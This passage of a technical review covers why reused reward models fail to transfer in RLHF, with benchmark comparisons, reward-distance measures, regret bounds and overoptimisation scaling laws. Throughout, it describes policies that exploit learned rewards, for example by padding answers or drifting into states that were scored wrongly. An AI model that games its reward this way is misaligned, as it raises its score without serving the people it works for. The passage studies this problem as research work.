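For the second test, Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, used prompts from the Tulu developers' preference data mixture, and applied the same penalty for drifting from the starting model. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, compared with 60.3 for Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned from the same preference data without a separate reward model.

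| Reward model's starting model and data | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, with Tulu preference data included | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu, with preference data from another source only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, with Tulu preference data included | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

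The benchmark can identify bad reward models. Those with flipped labels gave poor policies, and the worst cut the starting score by 16 points. But above a score of about 50, the benchmark stopped separating the matched reward models in the first row. The one that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one that scored 68.5 produced a policy that scored 59.8. Across those nine models, benchmark score correlates at about 0.71 with best-of-16 results but at −0.26 with PPO results. This is no evidence that a higher benchmark score improves PPO results, though nine models are too few to conclude that it worsens them.

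The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at choosing among Tulu's responses. As training rewards for Tulu, they did worse than all nine matched models. The one that ranked first on both the benchmark and a best-of-16 trial with the actual policy raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5.

Other benchmarks would have misled the developer in the same way. Malik and colleagues scored the 17 reward models on the first RewardBench and two other collections, and the Llama-based ones ranked at or near the top each time.

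### What the lineage comparison can separate

Malik and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to lineage. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base and split only in post-training, when different teams taught them to follow instructions. By their account, even that late split was enough to cause the drop. A reward model could start from a different stage of the same branch as the policy without the same drop. Two of the nine matched reward models started from a later version of Tulu that had already been through reinforcement learning, and their policies reached 59.8 and 59.9.

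One comparison isolates the effect of the starting model fairly well, because a Llama-based and a Tulu-based reward model were trained on the same preference data, with the same learning rate, for one epoch. The Llama-based model scored higher on the benchmark (69.5 against 60.0), but its policy scored lower (56.4 against 59.5). Another Tulu-based reward model with the same listed settings gave 60.3, so the gap between the Llama-based and Tulu-based results is larger than the difference between the two Tulu-based runs.

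The evidence about training prompts is weaker. The reward models in the third row of the table were trained only on the Skywork collection, which has different prompts from the ones used in PPO. But Skywork also differs from the Tulu data in its responses, labels and size (about 80,000 pairs against 270,000), and the Tulu data include responses written by the starting policy. Any of these differences could explain a loss of one to three points. Adding the Tulu data to the Skywork data removed the loss, which is consistent with all of these explanations.

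A larger weakness in the design is that every run trained the same policy. If lineage matters because the reward model has to match the policy, then Llama-based reward models should do better than Tulu-based ones when the policy is Llama. Without that reverse experiment, it remains possible that the Llama-based reward models are poor training rewards for any policy. The scale of the scores could also contribute, because a reward model with a narrower range of scores gives the drift penalty more weight. The gap remained when the runs with Llama-based reward models were repeated with a weaker penalty, which makes this explanation less likely but does not exclude it.

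The Llama-based reward models ranked the starting policy's responses very well in the best-of-16 tests, so the trouble probably begins when training moves the policy towards responses it rarely wrote before. In a separate experiment with 977 prompts and eight language models, Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank text from their own starting model's family higher than other reward models do. Such sensitivity to a model's style might pull a policy in an unhelpful direction, but they didn't train a policy in that experiment.

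Each PPO result comes from the best checkpoint across several settings, so the reported numbers don't show how quickly each run deteriorated after that checkpoint. The mismatched reward models look bad even with this favorable selection.

Malik and colleagues advise developers with a new policy to reuse the preference data and training settings, but to train a new reward model from a language model in the policy's own lineage. This costs far less than collecting new labels, though it is less convenient than reusing a finished reward model.

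### Benchmarks for unfamiliar preferences

A new policy may produce responses with a different length, tone and format, and new users may want different answers to the same question. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether reward models can handle these differences.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes it the best choice, and each prompt comes in three wordings. In a set about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal response fits a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, chatty one fits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that always scores one style highest will therefore be right for one prompt in four.

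The best of 24 reward models picked the right response out of four 49.27% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It was a large language model that ranked all four responses at once, and it gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt in only 16% of cases. The best ordinary reward model, which outputs a single score, did almost as well (49.16%) and was consistent in 58% of cases. It was 70% accurate when comparing pairs of responses, so a developer who only looked at pairs would have greatly overestimated its ability to find the best response.

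The benchmarks can also rank reward models differently. A Llama-based version of Skywork-Reward-V2 leads RewardBench 2 with 84.1, ahead of a Qwen-based version at 78.4. On RMGAP the Qwen-based version comes first, with 49.2% against 46.6%. Zhou and Li didn't train any policies, and they note that better benchmark results may not lead to better policies. RMGAP can expose a fixed preference for certain styles, but nobody has shown how much that preference harms training.

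*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did include training runs. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two accurate, relevant responses, one that meets a particular user's stated needs and one that ignores them. The best reward model scored 75.9% in its strongest subject area. The researchers then used six reward models to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and had a larger language model grade its responses against each user's needs. Before training, the policy averaged 0.136.

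| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| Skywork-V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The data from Ma and colleagues don't support their conclusion that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. The rank correlation is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, and with only six reward models it would have to reach about 0.89 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. InternLM2 1.8B barely beat guessing on the benchmark but produced the second-best policy. Leaving out that one reward model would raise the PPO correlation to 0.9, so six models are too few to establish how well the benchmark predicts. The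 benchmark did do better than two earlier collections of personal preferences, whose PPO correlations were 0.03 and 0.14.

Best-of-16 predicted the order of the PPO results here, except for one swapped pair of neighbours. But it did not predict that two of the six reward models would make the policy worse in PPO, since all six improved on the starting policy in best-of-16. Ma and colleagues used no penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may have made those failures more severe.

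The policy belongs to the Qwen family and none of the six reward models does, yet two of them more than doubled its score, so a lineage mismatch evidently doesn't make every run fail. This policy was much smaller than Tulu and started from a very low score, so it may have had room for easy improvements that even a badly matched reward model could produce.

### Distances between reward functions

Benchmarks sample a reward model's choices. A more direct approach is to compare the learned reward function with the true one, after removing differences that don't matter. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021) introduced a three-step method for doing this, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. McKinney and colleagues used EPIC in their small grid.

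The calculation first removes potential shaping, which changes the rewards of individual steps without changing the best policy. For a step from state s to state s′, let m(s) be the average reward for steps out of s, and let M be the average over all steps, with states drawn from a distribution that the experimenter chooses. Leaving out actions for simplicity, the adjusted reward is

C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

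Adding a shaping term to R changes the averages by exactly the amount needed to cancel it. The second step normalises the adjusted rewards, so multiplying them all by ten makes no difference. The third computes the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

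In this example, a delivery robot is either at the depot or at the customer, and at each step it can stay or move. The true reward is 4 for each trip from the depot to the customer, and γ is 0.5. The table shows the true reward and two learned ones, before and after the adjustment, with all four possible steps weighted equally.

| Step | True | Model A | Model B | True, adjusted | A, adjusted | B, adjusted |
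|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Depot to customer | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Customer to depot | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Stay at customer | 0 | 4 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The true reward averages 2 over steps out of the depot, 0 over steps out of the customer's address, and 1 over all four steps. The adjusted reward for a delivery is therefore 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The other entries are calculated the same way.

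Before the adjustment, model B looks better because it matches the true reward on three steps out of four, while model A matches it on one and gives no reward for a delivery. After the adjustment, model A matches the true reward exactly, so its EPIC distance is 0. Model B's correlation with the true reward is 0.45, which gives a distance of 0.53. Model A rewards the return trip instead of the delivery, but the robot has to return before it can deliver again, so the best policy is the same. Model B rewards the robot for waiting at the customer's address, so a policy trained on it would deliver once and stay there.

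EPIC depends on which transitions the experimenter chooses. If they come mostly from the sampler's behaviour, the distance may miss an error in a region that only a relearner would visit. If they cover everything equally, the distance can grow because of errors that no sensible policy would encounter, much as it did in McKinney and colleagues' small grid. The averages m and M may also include steps that the environment doesn't allow, such as a robot jumping across town. A learned reward can take any value on such steps.

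STARC (standardised reward comparison) addresses this by using the environment's real dynamics. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2024) define it as a family of distances. To compare two reward functions, one version averages each reward over the next states that each action can actually lead to, removes shaping using the value function of a fixed reference policy, and divides the result by its overall size. It then measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. STARC therefore treats two reward functions as equal if they differ only in how they divide the same average reward among an action's possible outcomes, while EPIC can treat them as different.

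The main improvement is a guarantee in both directions. A small STARC distance limits how much true reward a policy can lose by improving its learned reward, and a large distance means that some such change would lose a lot of true reward. The guarantee applies to the environment whose dynamics went into the calculation, so the experimenter has to recompute the distance if the next run takes place in another environment.

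Wen and colleagues point out that EPIC and STARC both need a true reward to compare with. Language-model developers don't have one, but they could measure the distance from their reward model to a gold reward model, or between two reward models trained with different seeds. A large distance between the two seeds' models would prove that at least one is wrong, but a small distance would prove little, because both may have learned the same mistake from the same data.

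### Why a low average error can still mean high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reward model can have low average error on its training distribution and still lead to high regret. The training data determine how much each behaviour counts towards that average, but a new policy can produce those behaviours at different frequencies. Even knowing the exact average error might therefore not be enough for a developer to rule out failure.

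Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores every response perfectly except for one odd kind that makes up 0.1% of the data. Those responses have a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives them 1, so its average error is only 0.001. If the best ordinary response is worth 0.9, a policy that maximises the learned reward will always give the odd response and get a true reward of 0 instead of 0.9. Testing the reward model on more pairs from the same distribution would still show a tiny average error.

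A guarantee needs a limit on how much more often a policy can produce a behaviour than the data contain it. Let ε be the average error on the data, and let C be the largest such ratio, for both the trained policy and the best one. The trained policy's true reward can fall short of its learned reward by at most Cε, and the best policy's learned reward can fall short of its true reward by at most Cε as well. If training finds the policy with the highest learned reward, then

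regret ≤ 2Cε.

In the example, C is 1,000 and ε is 0.001, so the bound is 2, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.00005.

Low error guarantees low regret if the data cover every behaviour that a policy might adopt and the error is small enough for the rarest of them. A small control task may meet both conditions. A language model can produce so many different responses that some are always nearly absent from the data, and the required error becomes unattainably small. A penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages rare behaviour, but the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. Turning a one-in-a-thousand response into a certainty takes a KL divergence, the usual measure of drift, of ln 1000, or about 7. The bound also describes the worst case. Many reward models with rare errors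 will train good policies, because the errors happen to be underestimates or affect responses that the policy never produces.

Held-out accuracy has the same limitation because it tests the reward model on data with the old frequencies. Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models show that a reward model can score high on this test and still lead to a poor training result.

### Forecasting the turning point

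A developer who has already started a run can ask the narrower question of how long the policy will keep improving before overoptimisation sets in. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found formulas for the whole curve of the policy's improvement and decline. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each one.

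They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For best-of-N, the divergence follows from N alone, as ln N − (N − 1)/N. The gain in gold score over the starting policy was close to

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N,

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early gains and β how fast errors overtake them. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues link α to independent noise, the harmless kind of error, which makes gains smaller than the reward model predicts. They link β mainly to responses outside the reward model's training data, where its score and the gold score diverge. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies trained against them could move further before declining.

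Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, this is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Suppose a developer measures a gold gain of 0.75 at d = 1 (the best of about 6 responses) and 0.9375 at d = 1.5 (the best of about 25). Dividing each gain by d gives 0.75 and 0.625, so β is 0.25 and α is 1. The formula predicts a peak gain of 1 at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and N is about 147. Beyond that point, drawing more responses makes the chosen one worse on average.

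For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak gain is about 1.8, at a d of about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than the other method for a given improvement, so equal divergences don't mean equal amounts of optimisation.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, then found that it held up to N = 60,000. But when there are few early points, small measurement errors change the forecast a lot. If the second gain in the example were 0.96 instead of 0.9375, the predicted peak would move from the best of 147 responses to the best of about 350. Forecasts for reinforcement learning are even more sensitive to these errors because the other formula contains an exponential.

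The curve is also an average over many prompts, and no single question would have revealed its turning point. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers from the policy, the reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

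Several of their results are relevant to reuse. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs seemed about equally robust to best-of-N, regardless of model size and amount of data, but the researchers call the evidence weak. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as the one with 1.2 billion. This suggests that a forecast might also hold for a larger policy, but both policies came from the GPT-3 family and learned from the same demonstrations, so a forecast for a policy from another family would be a guess.

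Later work has applied the formula to more training methods but has done less to improve its forecasts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning version also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs. When GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold reward model, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. A correction for response length changed the trade-off between quality and drift but did not prevent overoptimisation. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before training has gone through the data once, so a developer can't treat the first pass as safe.

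Fresh labels can delay the peak. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a reinforcement learning run into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, should add βd ln k to the final gain if α and β stay constant. Going from one stage to two would add 0.69βd, but from three to four only 0.29βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a gold reward model and found a similar pattern. Overoptimisation shrank over successive iterations, but the improvements began to level off after the third, and some overoptimisation remained.

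All of these forecasts need gold scores from the new run to estimate α and β. They also assume that the policy improves at first, which may not happen in a transfer failure. A short pilot run with a few gold measurements would detect such a failure, using a fraction of the compute of a full retraining test.

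## Why a reward model that worked once fails in another run

A pilot run can show that a reward model has failed to transfer, but not why. The remedy depends on the cause. New labels help with some failures, others call for a different type of reward model, and sometimes the problem is partly in the policy. The research points to six main causes, which produce different signs in a run.

### Missing coverage

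The simplest cause is a gap in the training data. For example, a policy might be able to settle in any of three states when the labellers saw clips of only two.

| State | In the training data | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| B | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| C | No | −1 | 3 |

The labellers preferred A to B 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a gap of 1, and the learned scores match this exactly. No comparison involved C, so the network extrapolates from A and B and happens to give C a score of 3.

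The sampler looks fine: it settled in A early on, when the reward model scored C lower, and it collects a true return of 10 in a ten-step episode. Held-out accuracy looks fine too, because the held-out pairs also compare only A with B. But a relearner starts with random moves and soon reaches C, where the learned reward is 3 per step. Once it has learned to stay in C, its learned return is 30 but its true return is −10, so its regret is 20.

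A few labels comparing A with C would have prevented this. People would prefer A 88% of the time, but the learned scores imply 12%. Each time someone chose A over C, the loss would be 2.13, compared with 0.31 when someone chooses A over B, so training would quickly push C's score down.

The reward model can also score a state too low. If C's true reward were 2 but the reward model scored it at −3, the relearner would avoid C and settle in A. Its logs would look normal, and only a control run on the true reward would show that it had missed the best state.

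In HalfCheetah, the gap may have been a shortage of poor clips from skilled samplers. *Position* (2026), which argues that reward models for robots need data on bad behaviour, describes a similar symptom. When three reward models scored videos of real robots failing at their tasks, all three gave rising rewards throughout, even during the frames that showed the failure. Their agreement with human rankings also fell towards chance as the tasks became more complex. A reward model trained mostly on successes could fit its data just by scoring later frames higher, although the rising scores alone don't prove that this happened.

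In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on the same prompts but with different mixtures of responses. Their policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and a stronger reward model served as the gold standard. The mixtures ranged from pairs written entirely by the policy to pairs taken entirely from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by other language models.

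The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs of the policy's responses. The one trained on the policy's responses ranked 63% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly. A developer who tested both on UltraFeedback would have picked the first, which was less accurate on this policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that training a policy with reward models like the first worked poorly and tended to raise the policy's score without improving its responses.

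Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on the policy's own responses, perhaps because their models differed only in label errors, so there was no difference in coverage to detect.

When coverage is the problem, the relearner's behaviour has few close matches in the reward model's training data. Reward models trained on the same data with different seeds also tend to score that behaviour differently, because no labels constrain their scores there. The most direct check is to label some of the new behaviour, retrain the reward model and see whether the error goes away. If the data already contains a few examples of the behaviour, giving those pairs more weight may be enough.

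### Several rewards that fit the same data

More data from the original environment would have fixed the three-state example, but in other cases even unlimited data from there would leave the reward undetermined. Skalse and colleagues give a criterion for when this ambiguity matters, based on all the reward functions that would have produced the same data as the true one. If they all lead to the same best policies in the environment where the developer plans to use the reward model, the ambiguity is harmless. If one of them leads to a worse policy there, the learning algorithm might learn that one.

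Suppose every episode ends in one of three outcomes, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and the labellers never make a mistake. Their choices reveal the order of the outcomes but not the gaps between them, so rewards of 0, 9 and 10 fit just as well. If a policy can choose any outcome, both reward functions lead it to the best one. Now suppose a new environment offers either the middle outcome for certain or an even gamble between the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 5 under both reward functions, but the middle outcome is worth 1 under the true one and 9 under the learned one. A policy trained on the learned reward would wrongly turn down the gamble.

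Labellers' mistakes can help show how large the difference in reward between two outcomes is. If people err as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, they choose the best outcome over the middle one 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and almost always when it is 9, so the size of the gap can be inferred from how often they choose each outcome. This requires many labels for each comparison and errors that follow exactly this pattern, and Skalse and colleagues don't expect real data to meet these conditions. Even if it did, comparisons that cover only complete episodes would leave potential shaping undetermined.

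Shaping becomes a problem when the reward model's input doesn't include the state an action leads to. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) studies this problem in rewards inferred from an expert's demonstrations. A reward that depends on the state and the action can fit the demonstrations by scoring each action according to how well it worked in the original environment. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a charger to its right, and command 1 moves it right while command 2 moves it left. A reward of 0 for command 1 and −1 for command 2 reproduces the expert's behaviour. If the next robot's motors are wired the other way round, the same reward trains it to move away from the charger. A reward for being at the charger would work for both robots.

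Fu and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on the state alone. Their method learns two functions together, a reward g(s) and a potential h(s), and combines them as

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The shaping potential captures which moves were good in the old environment, and the developer reuses only the reward term g. This term provably matches the true reward up to a constant if the true reward, like g, depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic. In experiments, policies trained on such rewards behaved optimally or nearly so after the dynamics changed, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

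They also state the converse, that only a state-only reward can transfer to every environment. This is too strong for a reward model that takes the next state as an input, because potential shaping is then harmless. State-only rewards also can't express anything that depends on the action, such as HalfCheetah's penalty for effort.

Changed dynamics matter more for a language model that operates software than for one that only writes answers. The same command can have different effects on different systems, while adding a given word to a response always produces the same longer response.

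Small ambiguities in the reward matter more when two behaviours score almost the same. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that a small change in the reward can change the best policy completely, even though the value of the best policy changes by at most the size of the change divided by 1 − γ. For example, if two answers score 5.00 and 5.01, the best policy always gives the second, but lowering the second score by 0.02 makes the best policy always give the first. Two reward models trained on the same data could easily differ by that much. The switch does no harm if the answers are equally good, but their scores may be close only because the reward ignores something important, such as whether the reasoning behind a correct answer is sound.

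Xu also proves that a bonus for randomness removes the jump. With a bonus of weight 0.1, the policy would give the second answer 52.5% of the time before the change and 47.5% after it. But the bonus makes the policy choose the better answer less reliably when there is a real difference.

A developer can test for ambiguity by training new policies in both the old and the new environment. If the policies succeed in the old environment but fail in the new one while the reward model still scores them highly, the data probably didn't determine the reward well enough for it to work in the new environment. More labels from the old environment won't help much. Skalse and colleagues' results suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

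### Cues that merely accompany quality

A reward model can also have plenty of relevant data and fit it for the wrong reason. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this by splitting the learned score into two parts,

r = αq + (1 − α)s.

Suppose a reward model scores an answer as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true quality, s is some other feature that people's choices happened to favour, and α is the weight on quality. Let α be 0.7 and let s be length, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the original data, the better answers are also longer. An answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0.8 scores 0.8, and an answer with q = 0.4 and s = 0.4 scores 0.4, so the reward model ranks them correctly. Then a new policy starts to pad its answers. A padded answer with q = 0.5 and s = 1 scores 0.65, while a concise one with q = 0.8 and s = 0.2 scores only 0.62, so training favours the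 padding.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such cues in two collections of human preferences, PRISM and Community. For each collection, they trained the same reward model, based on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, on 25 different subsets of the data. Each preference pair appeared in 20 of the subsets, so five of the resulting models never trained on it. A pair's memorisation score is the probability that models trained on the pair gave to the person's choice, minus the probability that the other models gave to it. If those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.60, the score is 0.35. A high score suggests that the other pairs taught the reward model little about this one, or taught it to favour the response the person rejected.

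They then used language models to annotate 84 features of each response, added the information that came with the datasets, and trained a small network to predict the memorisation scores.

In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the responses, and which model wrote a response was among the strongest predictors. The reward models weren't given the language models' names, but they could pick up on style. They did much worse on unseen pairs when a person had rejected a response from a generally popular model. In Community, one model wrote all the responses at a given turn, so this cue was unavailable. There, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between them and the other users in English proficiency or choice of topics.

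The reward models learned to favour longer or more compliant responses as a general rule. They did well on unseen pairs when people preferred such responses, but they had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. This makes them poorly suited to reuse, because the general rule still applies to a new policy's responses but the memorised exceptions don't.

The reward models also memorised many easy pairs, in which the person had strongly preferred one response. Verhoeven and colleagues think the loss function encourages this. Even when the reward model already ranks a pair correctly, widening the score gap from 2 to 4 lowers the loss on that pair from 0.13 to 0.02. Memorising easy pairs leaves less capacity for the subtle ones, where memorising would be useful.

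These estimates are noisy because each pair was missing from only five subsets, and the features explained between a third and two thirds of the variation. The analysis also doesn't establish that the associations it found are causal. A reduced version of the experiment with a larger reward model led to the same conclusions. Verhoeven and colleagues didn't train policies, so their study shows that reward models depend on cues that a new policy could disrupt, but it doesn't measure how much harm this would cause. Sensitivity to a writer's style might contribute to the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found, though neither study tested the connection.

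Comparing reward models trained with different seeds helps to tell whether a failure comes from a misleading cue or from missing coverage. If the cue is in the data, the models are all likely to learn it and agree on the wrong score, so averaging them won't help much. In the training logs, a feature such as length then keeps growing in every relearner while true quality stalls. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest evaluating on groups that are absent from the training data, such as all responses by one language model or all labels from one group of users. If accuracy is much lower on these groups than on randomly held-out pairs, the reward model probably relies on something specific to the groups it trained on.

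### Scores taken from a language model's own probabilities

Two reward models can start from the same language model, train on the same pairs with the same loss, and still generalise differently. An explicit reward model has a reward head, which turns the last hidden state into a score. An implicit reward model has no such layer and calculates its score from the probability of the response:

score = β ln(π(response) / π_ref(response)).

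Here π is the trained language model, π_ref is the same model before training, and β is a constant. If training makes a response 100 times more likely and β is 0.1, the response scores 0.46. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also produces an implicit reward model, so developers may already have one to reuse.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that asked whether the language model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both types of reward model ranked all of the original responses correctly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked them all correctly, but the implicit models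 were right only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

The reason lies in how a training step on one response affects another. Suppose training changes only the final layer and leaves the hidden states fixed. In an explicit reward model, a step on a preference pair then changes the score of another response in proportion to

h · (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h is that response's hidden state and h⁺ and h⁻ are those of the preferred and rejected responses. If h⁺ is (1, 0), h⁻ is (0, 1), and a paraphrase of the preferred response has the hidden state (0.9, 0.1), the product is 0.8. The paraphrase's score goes up even if it shares no words with the original.

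In an implicit reward model, the effect also depends on the exact words. The probabilities of all next words add up to 1, so making "Yes" more likely takes probability from alternatives such as "Absolutely". Training on one wording can therefore lower the score of another that means the same thing. For one-word responses with fixed hidden states, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model never exceeds 50% accuracy on words absent from its training data.

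They also ran larger tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same collection | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same collection | 97.1% | 97.2% |
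| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward models did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When reward models trained on chat were applied to mathematics and code, the implicit ones did better by ten points, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why. Implicit reward models are therefore not always the worse choice, but changed wording is a common problem when a reward model is reused, because a policy from another model family will often express the same content differently.

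The need to generate responses doesn't explain why implicit reward models do worse than explicit ones. Other researchers had suggested that it does, because implicit models must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on a puzzle that is much harder to solve than to check: finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit models picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more often than the explicit ones, even though they never produced a correct route.

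The study measured accuracy and didn't train policies on the two types of reward model. A developer who suspects an implicit reward model can train a reward head on the same language model and preference pairs, then use both to score the new policy's responses. If only the implicit model scores them incorrectly, its form is probably the cause, but if both do, the data are a more likely cause.

### Scores too close together

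A policy can also learn very slowly from a reward model that ranks every response correctly. Reinforcement learning depends on differences between the scores of the responses that the policy generates. When those scores are nearly equal, they provide little signal for improving the policy, even if the reward model gives clearly different scores to other responses.

Suppose a reward model correctly ranks three answers and scores them at 0, 0.01 and 1. One policy gives the worst and the middle answer half the time each and almost never gives the best. For this policy, the variance of the scores is 0.000025. Another policy gives the worst and the best answer half the time each, and the variance is 0.25, or 10,000 times as large. With two possible answers, the gradient that pushes a policy towards the better one is

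p(1 − p) × (difference in score),

where p is the current probability of the better answer. This comes to 0.0025 for the first policy and 0.25 for the second, so the same reward model pushes the second policy 100 times as hard.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. The limit grows as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time 10 times longer. This holds for increases in both the true reward and the learned one. They also prove that a reward model that trains one starting policy quickly can train another arbitrarily slowly, while a second reward model does the reverse. The second proof assumes a policy simpler than a real language model, in which every possible response has its own adjustable probability.

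Their experiments with Pythia-2.8B support the theory. Besides the five reward models trained on different data mixtures, they built a sixth by moving the gold model's scores closer together without changing their order. They then put all the reward models on the same overall scale, so that higher variance meant better-separated scores, not just larger ones.

| Reward model | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
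|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the gold score much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model could raise the gold score faster than training on the gold model itself. But with further training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could start to fall.

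After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from very few reward models, and the correlation with accuracy is negative partly because of the squeezed model, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow.

A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies, and the best reward model varied from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score gave rewards with the highest variance for every policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most in training. But it was inaccurate, so the gold score didn't rise to match. High reward variance speeds up learning whether or not the reward model is accurate.

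Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO, even though its rescaling of rewards within each group might seem to avoid this problem.

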